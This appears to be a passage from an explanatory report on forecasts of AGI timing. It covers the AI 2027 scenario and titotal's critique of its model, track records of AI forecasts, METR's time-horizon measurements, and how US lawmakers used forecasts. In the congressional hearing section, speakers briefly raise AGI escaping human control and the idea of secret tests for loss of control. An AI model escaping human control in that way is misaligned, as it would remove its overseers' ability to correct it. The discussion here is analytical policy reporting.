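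They also gave a general argument for acceleration. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling would allow. They added that long tasks rely on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task has little left to learn before it can do a 2,000-year one.

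titotal had trouble believing the speed this implies. On the original settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which leaves hardly any time to train a new model. There is a further problem with using the argument to date the superhuman coder. Even if the curve must bend eventually, it might not do so while AI is still working on tasks of a few hours. Lifland's own experience of programming suggested that substantial acceleration would begin with tasks lasting weeks or months, and he conceded that the formula was too aggressive for shorter ones. He and his colleagues nonetheless concluded that they should have given acceleration more than a 45 percent chance.

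titotal also ran the calculation of AI's help backwards, to see what it implied about the past. It implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI was speeding up research on algorithms by only 3 to 30 percent. Lifland and colleagues traced this mainly to a bug. They had meant the gain over unaided research to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the gain would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, and research would go 1.87 times as fast as without AI. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which made research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

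titotal also objected to how the supplement presented RE-Bench. It charted past scores with a fitted curve that reached the target in 2026, but the simulations instead used each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the ranges elsewhere in the supplement, but still thought readers would assume the curve had produced the dates. Lifland agreed to make this clearer and defended adjusting the curve by judgement. His position is reasonable, since a curve fitted without any judgement would level off below scores that people had already achieved. But the chart shows only one of the things he considered, so readers can't use it to judge how precise the forecast is.

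The complaint that should worry lawmakers most is about a chart in the story. It showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve towards a superhuman coder in early 2027, but titotal discovered that the model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15 percent easier than the last, but the model used 10 percent. The chart also left out the two earliest AI systems in METR's data, which fitted the curve badly, and showed one recent system with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander had shared a version of the chart as *AI 2027*'s prediction. Lifland said it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After plotting real simulations that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed the chart did not represent them.

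Finally, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, without endorsing any of them. The fastest reached both forecasters' thresholds in mid-2026. A curve that kept to the long-run pace reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and one that levelled off never reached either. Lifland and colleagues liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, which implies that the horizon had doubled a little more than once every four months since early 2025. That rate is approximate because METR revised its method in between. It still counts against the slowest steady curve, but the horizon doubled fewer than four times over that period, which is too few to show whether growth is speeding up.

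### What the corrections changed

Lifland and colleagues calculated the combined effect of fixing the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller ones they found themselves. With Lifland's inputs, the fixes moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

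They called corrections of this size normal in a young field. They may be right, but a legislator who had relied on the model would have thought the event more likely than not by the end of 2027, although the corrected probability was less than one in three. Still, a 30 percent chance would be reason enough for most governments to prepare, and the correction weakened the forecast's date much more than its broad warning.

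titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little support from theory or data, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues replied that people cannot avoid making some assumption about AGI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, assumes that AGI is far off if she ignores it. The same applies to a committee that writes a law meant to last 20 years. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from a third writer, praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

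The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Lifland also favours plans that work under uncertainty and insists only that they cover short timelines. They still disagree about what the model adds. Because so many of its inputs were set by judgement, the model is mostly a careful record of what its authors already believed. That record is still useful, because titotal could use it to see which beliefs mattered and to find the one that a bug had distorted. But a lawmaker who has heard Lifland's opinion should not count his model as a second, independent piece of evidence.

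### Fiction or science

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and its logic thin. He accepted that the story was conceivable but thought it far more likely that events would go some other way. This is a fair description of the narrative, and its authors would agree with much of it. They credit Alexander, for example, with "the fun parts of the story". It is less fair to the supplements, which contain definitions, ranges and code. These are specific enough to check, and titotal was able to show that an error had shifted the date by nine months.

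titotal's version of the charge is harder to answer. The physicist has no objection to rough models or to science fiction, but objects to attaching one to the other and presenting the result as rigorous research. A reader may believe the story because of the charts, and pay attention to the charts because of the story, without checking whether either supports the other. The chart that the model had not produced is the clearest case.

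Marcus has also made a forecast, though it gives readers less to inspect than AI 2027 does. He wrote that AGI is "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. By November 2026, at least one well-known sceptic of short timelines, the researcher Ege Erdil, was less confident than that. In a debate with Kokotajlo, he put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

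### The dates since publication

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues started their first draft in January 2024, his median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2027. By publication it was 2028. The group has since changed both its dates and the milestones it emphasises. It now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers, which is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

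| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| September 2026 | AI does the whole of AI research | end of 2028 | not given |

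The dates moved later during 2025, partly because AI was progressing more slowly than in the story and partly because of the corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving them earlier again. METR's newer measurements showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

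By summer 2026, AI Futures Project had concluded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and different positions on the accelerating curve could lead to vastly different dates. Both problems were among titotal's complaints. The group kept the method alongside its newer one based on programmers' speed, and added a third based on AI companies' revenue.

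All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, so the methods were not independent. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and that Lifland saw results from a simple version of the programmer method before choosing his inputs for the full one.

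In November 2026, after METR reported on its work inside Anthropic, the group updated its dates again, moving them even earlier. The blogger TheZvi disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent, which implies that the group puts it at 50 percent or more. Patel reports that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027.

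A senator who wrote down "50 percent by the end of 2028" at the September hearing had an outdated figure within two months. About a year after Marcus announced that the scenario had been postponed, its lead author had returned to 2027, the year in the title, this time as his actual expectation. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but medians that move by two years or more in both directions within 20 months are too unstable to write into a law. The medians have moved much further over a longer period. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

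### Whether the title matched the uncertainty

The ranges held up better than anything else in the original forecast. Lifland's 80 percent range for the superhuman coder under the time-horizon method was 2025 to 2039, and the corrected median of late 2029 is well inside it. His final median of 2030 also needed little correction. He had set it later than the model's output, as he still does, and he now thinks this instinct was right. In such forecasts, the forecaster's final judgement is probably a better guide than the model's output, and it is likely to have a wider range and usually later dates.

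A reader who saw only the title, the story and its smooth chart had little reason to suspect that the authors' medians were later than 2027. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 was its modal year. A month later it added a warning to the timelines supplement that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland had hesitated to add such a warning, partly because he feared that people unfamiliar with these models would decide the forecast was useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. His fear is understandable, but lawmakers especially need the warning because they are the least able to find the judgement calls for themselves.

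Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models. In the case of *AI 2027*, a physicist did this work instead, in their spare time. The critique appeared more than two months after the scenario was published, and after the vice president had already read it.

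## How accurate AI forecasts have been

titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* model by reading its code. Another way to judge a forecast is to wait and compare it with what happens. Nearly all the AI forecasts that anyone has scored look ahead a few months or years. The only AGI forecasts with a result so far are those whose dates have passed.

### Dates that passed without AGI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, lists all three predictions. It includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so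 it can't show how often AI forecasts fail.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions more systematically for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same range of dates, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala could not say whose prediction was closest, because human-level AI had not arrived, but a lawmaker in 2012 would have had little reason to prefer an AI researcher's date to a journalist's.

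Researchers' forecasts in surveys have also been unstable. In 2022, their median date for machines doing every task was 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked again a year later, it was 2047, 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that the date for machines doing every occupation moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys gave researchers a good reason to reconsider, but someone who already expects AI to keep improving should not have to move a date by 13 years when it does.

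### Short questions with known answers

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

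The Brier score, a common way to score such answers, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Here the superforecasters would get (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts about 0.84. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a forecaster who gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 50 events should expect about one of them to happen. But when the institute scored other questions about AI benchmarks, it found both groups had also underestimated progress on those, the superforecasters more than the experts.

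Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel show a similar lag. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The longest time horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to those of the other two groups.

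An increase in the horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in about eight months implies one doubling every seven months, which is the average pace since 2019. Since 2024, however, the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, and at that pace the forecast for December would have been more than six hours. The typical panel member seems to have trusted the long-run trend, or doubted that the recent one would last.

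Panellists also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with the same success rate. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after the Mythos estimate, it would have reached eight hours in October 2026.

The superforecasters' views have moved closer to the experts'. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Nobody will be able to check these ratings for years.

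Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88 percent, but it reached 81. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

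Some track records are hard to interpret because the forecasts came without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 percent. Readers cannot tell whether the authors were well calibrated, because that rate would be excellent if they had thought each prediction about as likely as not, but poor if they had been 90 percent sure.

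Longer forecasts are even harder to grade. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight of its major predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade, and much of the essay's argument about rivalry between countries depends on it.

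### What a time horizon measures

Forecasters now rely heavily on METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR produces them. METR pays skilled people to do each software task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to estimate the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 percent. Because the people are new to the work, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a newly hired employee. Someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner.

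METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. In its latest update on the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Forecasters may soon have no good way to check the prediction they make most often.

Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have looked more impressive than it was, but this objection applies less to growth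 beyond half an hour.

Figures from records of real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate that its agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of around 16 minutes, even after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. For Google, the figure is about 9 minutes.

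In these figures, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the length of task that agents can be said to handle depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and just under 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person half a morning.

The type of task matters just as much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster had expected AI's 50 percent horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but the ratio seems to be around 20. The forecaster thinks the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

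### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 with the results and calculating how fast each measure had changed relative to the prediction. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. By that measure, its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

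Averaged over categories, progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median was 84. The authors preferred the category figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept up with the scenario. They were grading their own forecast, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the figure that makes it look worse.

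AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is treated as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the chart that the group had published in error, which is the one most readers saw.

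The group judged most of the story's descriptions to be on track. AI agents appeared and, as predicted, struggled to find wide use as personal assistants. But the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group now estimates the real lead at no more than two months. The authors acknowledge that some of the correct predictions were easy, since their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

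Outsiders have graded the scenario both more kindly and more harshly. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about a month behind the story. The scenario was then less than six months old, and covering five months of the story in six is 83 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive nearly five months late. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent grade came mostly from benchmarks and data centres. By the authors' own estimate, AI research had sped up only 17 percent as much as they had predicted, and the rest of the story depends on that speed-up. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's forecast.

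The story's numbers for 2026 were bolder. They included annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In a typical simulation, AI also reached an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by then. That is roughly 120 hours, far above the 16 hours at which METR's tests stop being reliable.

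By November, people disagreed about whether AI progress in 2026 was behind or ahead of the scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. The same month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's speedup of its own development was running five months ahead of the scenario.

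The two verdicts concern different quantities. Lifland and colleagues looked at how fast models improve, mainly on tasks that are easy to check. A company's researchers could work much faster with an assistant that handles many short tasks. Naam also acknowledges that the scenario states its forecast in METR's units and assumes real work is harder. A 100-fold gap is larger than some of the scenario's estimates allowed for, though Lifland had set his threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work partly because he expected real work to be harder.

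The group's grading of its own scenario also shows how misleading it can be to project a measured pace forward. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and with some allowance for slower growth in computing power, AI would have gone from automating coding in mid-2028 to superintelligence in mid-2030. About nine months after the grading, the same group thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

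### The report that surprised the forecasters

The group changed its mind mostly because of a single report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining unreleased models, training data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test results, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast.

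Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at under 4 percent. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the military news site Defense One that experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

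Forecasters could have anticipated some of this. Six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic's technical document for a new model had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters have reason to discount a company's claims about its own product, but in this case an outside team reviewed the evidence and estimated a higher figure.

Few people can check that figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause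 the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it.

METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true value is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.3, AI's contribution is about 1.24 times, within the range Greenblatt had forecast. The forecasters who said in November that they were wrong may therefore have been less wrong than they thought. TheZvi suspects that some of them went from ignoring the evidence to overreacting, and now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a serious possibility.

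### Too early and too late

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are much harder to dispute, because a computer can check a proof. In November, Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Within days, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to TheZvi's *AI #196*. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind was about 2050. That date now looks far too late, although Alpöge helped steer the work, so a strict judge might not credit it to AI alone.

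The table puts errors in both directions together.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer chess champion by 1968 | 1997 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Survey for 2025 analysed by Epoch AI | 88 percent on the same test by the end of 2025 | 81 percent |
| The same survey | AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 | About twice the forecast |
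| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3 percent chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing mathematical problem in about 2050 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project's model, August 2026 | Under 4 percent chance that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 times |

Adding a few years to every date would not correct these errors, because it would have improved Simon's forecasts but made the mathematical ones worse. The recent surprises have come where AI has advanced fastest, in work where a computer can tell whether an answer is right, such as mathematics and some programming. OpenAI's figures for ordinary research tasks are much less dramatic. A forecast of AGI has to cover both kinds of work, so an early success in mathematics is only partial evidence that the rest will come early.

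### Whether a good record carries over to AGI

Sarma and colleagues place little weight on any particular AGI date, but they consider the shift towards earlier dates robust because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, and under several definitions. They also consider growth in computing power and investment informative, because the first follows from the economics of hardware and the second reflects bets people have made with their own money.

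The record mostly supports this ranking. *AI 2027* predicted computing power better than most other things, with the possible exception of the largest single training run, which its authors think had not grown since February 2025. But they say most of their uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce. Forecasting computing power, the most predictable quantity, therefore still leaves the dates uncertain. Investment has a similar weakness, because investors can all make the same mistake.

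The trend toward earlier forecast dates is less reliable than it looks. Surveys, markets and models all respond to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. A single group can also reverse direction quickly, as the AI Futures Project did between 2025 and 2026. If forecasters can foresee that their dates will keep getting earlier, they should give an earlier date now.

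Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions may not be well calibrated on AGI. The 2022 tournament offers a partial test. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the short-term questions the institute could score. But the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median expert put it at 3 percent. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Lawmakers therefore could not have used the short-term results to decide which group's long-term estimates to trust.

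Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, if one thinks AI will speed up its own development and the other doesn't. Until recently, few short-term forecasting questions addressed that disagreement. METR's work at Anthropic does, and if METR's central estimate is right, people with strong records in forecasting AI got the answer wrong.

The warning applies less to forecasts with nearer dates. A forecast of AGI by the end of next year is a year-ahead forecast, though an unusual one, whereas AGI in 2050 is a different sort of question from those forecasters have practised on. Members of the AI Futures Project now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Anyone will be able to check in January 2028 whether such AI exists. Mother Jones quotes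 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warning of "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months. His warning will be harder to score because he did not say how large a chance he considers reasonable.

Even the result in 2028 will be weak evidence of which forecasters to trust. If such an AI exists by then, a forecaster who gave it a 65 percent chance will have done better than one who gave it 35 percent, but the odds that she is the better forecaster will have less than doubled.

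## What the public record in Washington shows, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, American politicians heard many forecasts of advanced AI, and transcripts, interviews, letters and bills record some of what they did next. The simplest test of whether a forecast influenced a policy is the order of events, because a forecast can't have caused a policy that came before it. Explicit citation is better evidence. If a senator quotes a probability in a letter, the forecast at least reached her office, although she may have quoted it to support something she already wanted.

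It is harder to judge what would have happened without the forecasts. American officials had worried about competition with China for more than a decade before *AI 2027*, so a politician could have given a speech about beating China to a new technology even if no one had published an AI forecast. Some forecasts may also have had more influence than the public record shows, because politicians seldom announce that they have changed their minds and private briefings leave no transcript.

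### A date that witnesses dismissed

At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing in the summer of 2023, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said Elon Musk had told another member of Congress that AGI was five to six years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Khanna said the timeline surprised him and asked three expert witnesses for their own estimates.

Three experts played down Elon Musk's predictions for AI, according to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called talk of AGI a "distraction" from putting existing AI to use. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at DataRobot, agreed, though she thought the field was heading in that direction.

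Musk's forecast reached the witnesses through two politicians, without whatever reasoning he had given for it, so they could respond only to the number. The forecast had no visible effect on policy. The House had passed its defence bill the week before, and the bill's AI provisions, which encouraged the Pentagon to use AI and to study its own weaknesses, did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

Musk's date looks less eccentric now that Kokotajlo has told the Senate there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Nobody yet knows whether either man is right. But a member who treated the panel's agreement in 2023 as settled would have dismissed a date that serious forecasters later shared.

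### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would eventually run its own AGI project. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project. MeriTalk reports that a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI was the top recommendation of the commission's 32.

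The order of events is consistent with the essay having influenced the commission's report, but no published document appears to show that it did. In a forum discussion titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project style AI*, a commenter guesses that Ivanka Trump did more for the cause by sharing the essay on social media than the commission did with its report. The commenter is guessing about how much Donald Trump values personal loyalty, and treats the essay and the report as separate events.

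The resemblance between the essay and the commission's report is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because people in Washington often use the Manhattan Project as a comparison. Two House members from different parties did so at a single hearing in June 2025 without mentioning either the essay or the commission. The report itself adds little evidence, since it mentions AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, in the parts that recommend the programme.

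The commission also left its goal unclear. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every field of thought, then added that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different targets, possibly years apart. If Congress had funded the programme, it would not have known which one it was paying for.

### What Vance said about AI 2027

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). By May he had read the scenario. He said so in an interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), which is also the best record of what he thought of it.

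Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution while Vance was in office. Vance replied that new technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. He said the country has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and that AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. Douthat pointed out that this was slow compared with the forecasts, and Vance agreed. He had read the scenario but still expected much more gradual change.

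Vance was more worried about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world in which "there is no cybersecurity" and no bank account is safe. He mentioned at this point that he had read the paper. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was not equipped to provide.

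*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* concludes that if AI 2027 was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed completely. A commenter replies that Washington usually responds to any new technology by saying America must beat China, so it was remarkable that one piece of writing kept the vice president from dismissing a pause outright. Vance was less scornful in May than he had been in Paris. But it was Douthat who raised the idea of a pause, and a politician who answers "I don't know" to a hypothetical question has not committed to anything. No policy is known to have followed from Vance's reading of AI 2027.

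### One date, many policies

On 25 June 2025, three witnesses testified about AI before the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China. A forecast much like the one in *AI 2027* recurs throughout the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), though nobody mentions *AI 2027* itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027.

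Two members tried to use the date in Clark's forecast to plan policy. Khanna asked when the government would need standard safety tests, and Clark worked back from the date and said they should ideally be ready within a year. Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, was thinking about a vote due that week on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Clark said that with so little time, Congress should either write federal rules or leave the states free to act. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes.

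The following week, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from its budget bill. Clark's date probably had little influence on the vote. Such a lopsided result suggests that senators had a variety of reasons, and many had been talking about child safety and states' rights.

The table shows what other speakers wanted after hearing much the same forecast.

| Speaker | Main worry | What the speaker wanted |
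|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | The first country to reach superintelligence will probably dominate the century | The urgency of the Manhattan Project, and tax credits for clean energy to power it |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | AGI could escape human control, and China could use it to suppress people | A law requiring AGI to be aligned with human values, and a ban on Chinese AI in the federal government |
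| Dusty Johnson, Republican | Losing the race could cause a global crisis | To win, without letting safety work slow the country too much |
| Thomas Mahnken, defence analyst | Americans could tie themselves in knots over what might go wrong | Faster adoption, and measures to slow China |
| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | People could lose control of superintelligence | Secret government tests for loss of control, and narrow talks with China |

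Johnson's reaction shows that alarm alone does little to determine which policy a lawmaker favors. He said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, concluded that America had to win, and asked whether too much attention to safety could slow it down. Mahnken answered "absolutely". Clark disagreed, comparing safety features to the seat belts and airbags that helped car makers sell more cars.

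A member of Congress can use a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive to estimate how long she has to prepare. To choose between slowing down and racing, she must also judge whether the greater danger is the technology or a rival getting it first. A member who thinks China would build it regardless can hear the most frightening forecast and still vote for more data centres. Beall tried to separate the two concerns by describing two races, one against China for commercial dominance and one of "humanity against time" to make superintelligence safe, but most members kept talking about a single race.

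### The adviser who felt misled

Marcus reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to a later date in 2025. Marcus went much further, claiming that the White House was taking its cues from podcasts that were "all in" on *AI 2027*, and that the country had built its whole AI policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it.

The timing suggests that *AI 2027* did not cause that policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed an order promoting American leadership in AI three days later. The scenario came out in April. A belief that AGI was close may still have influenced those decisions, but that belief must have come from another source.

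Krishnan's anger is better evidence of how officials remember forecasts. He seems to have taken the scenario's most likely year almost as a promise. He may have believed the date, or he may have welcomed a chance to discredit people who wanted rules his administration opposed. Marcus's account fits either explanation.

### A model that officials could test

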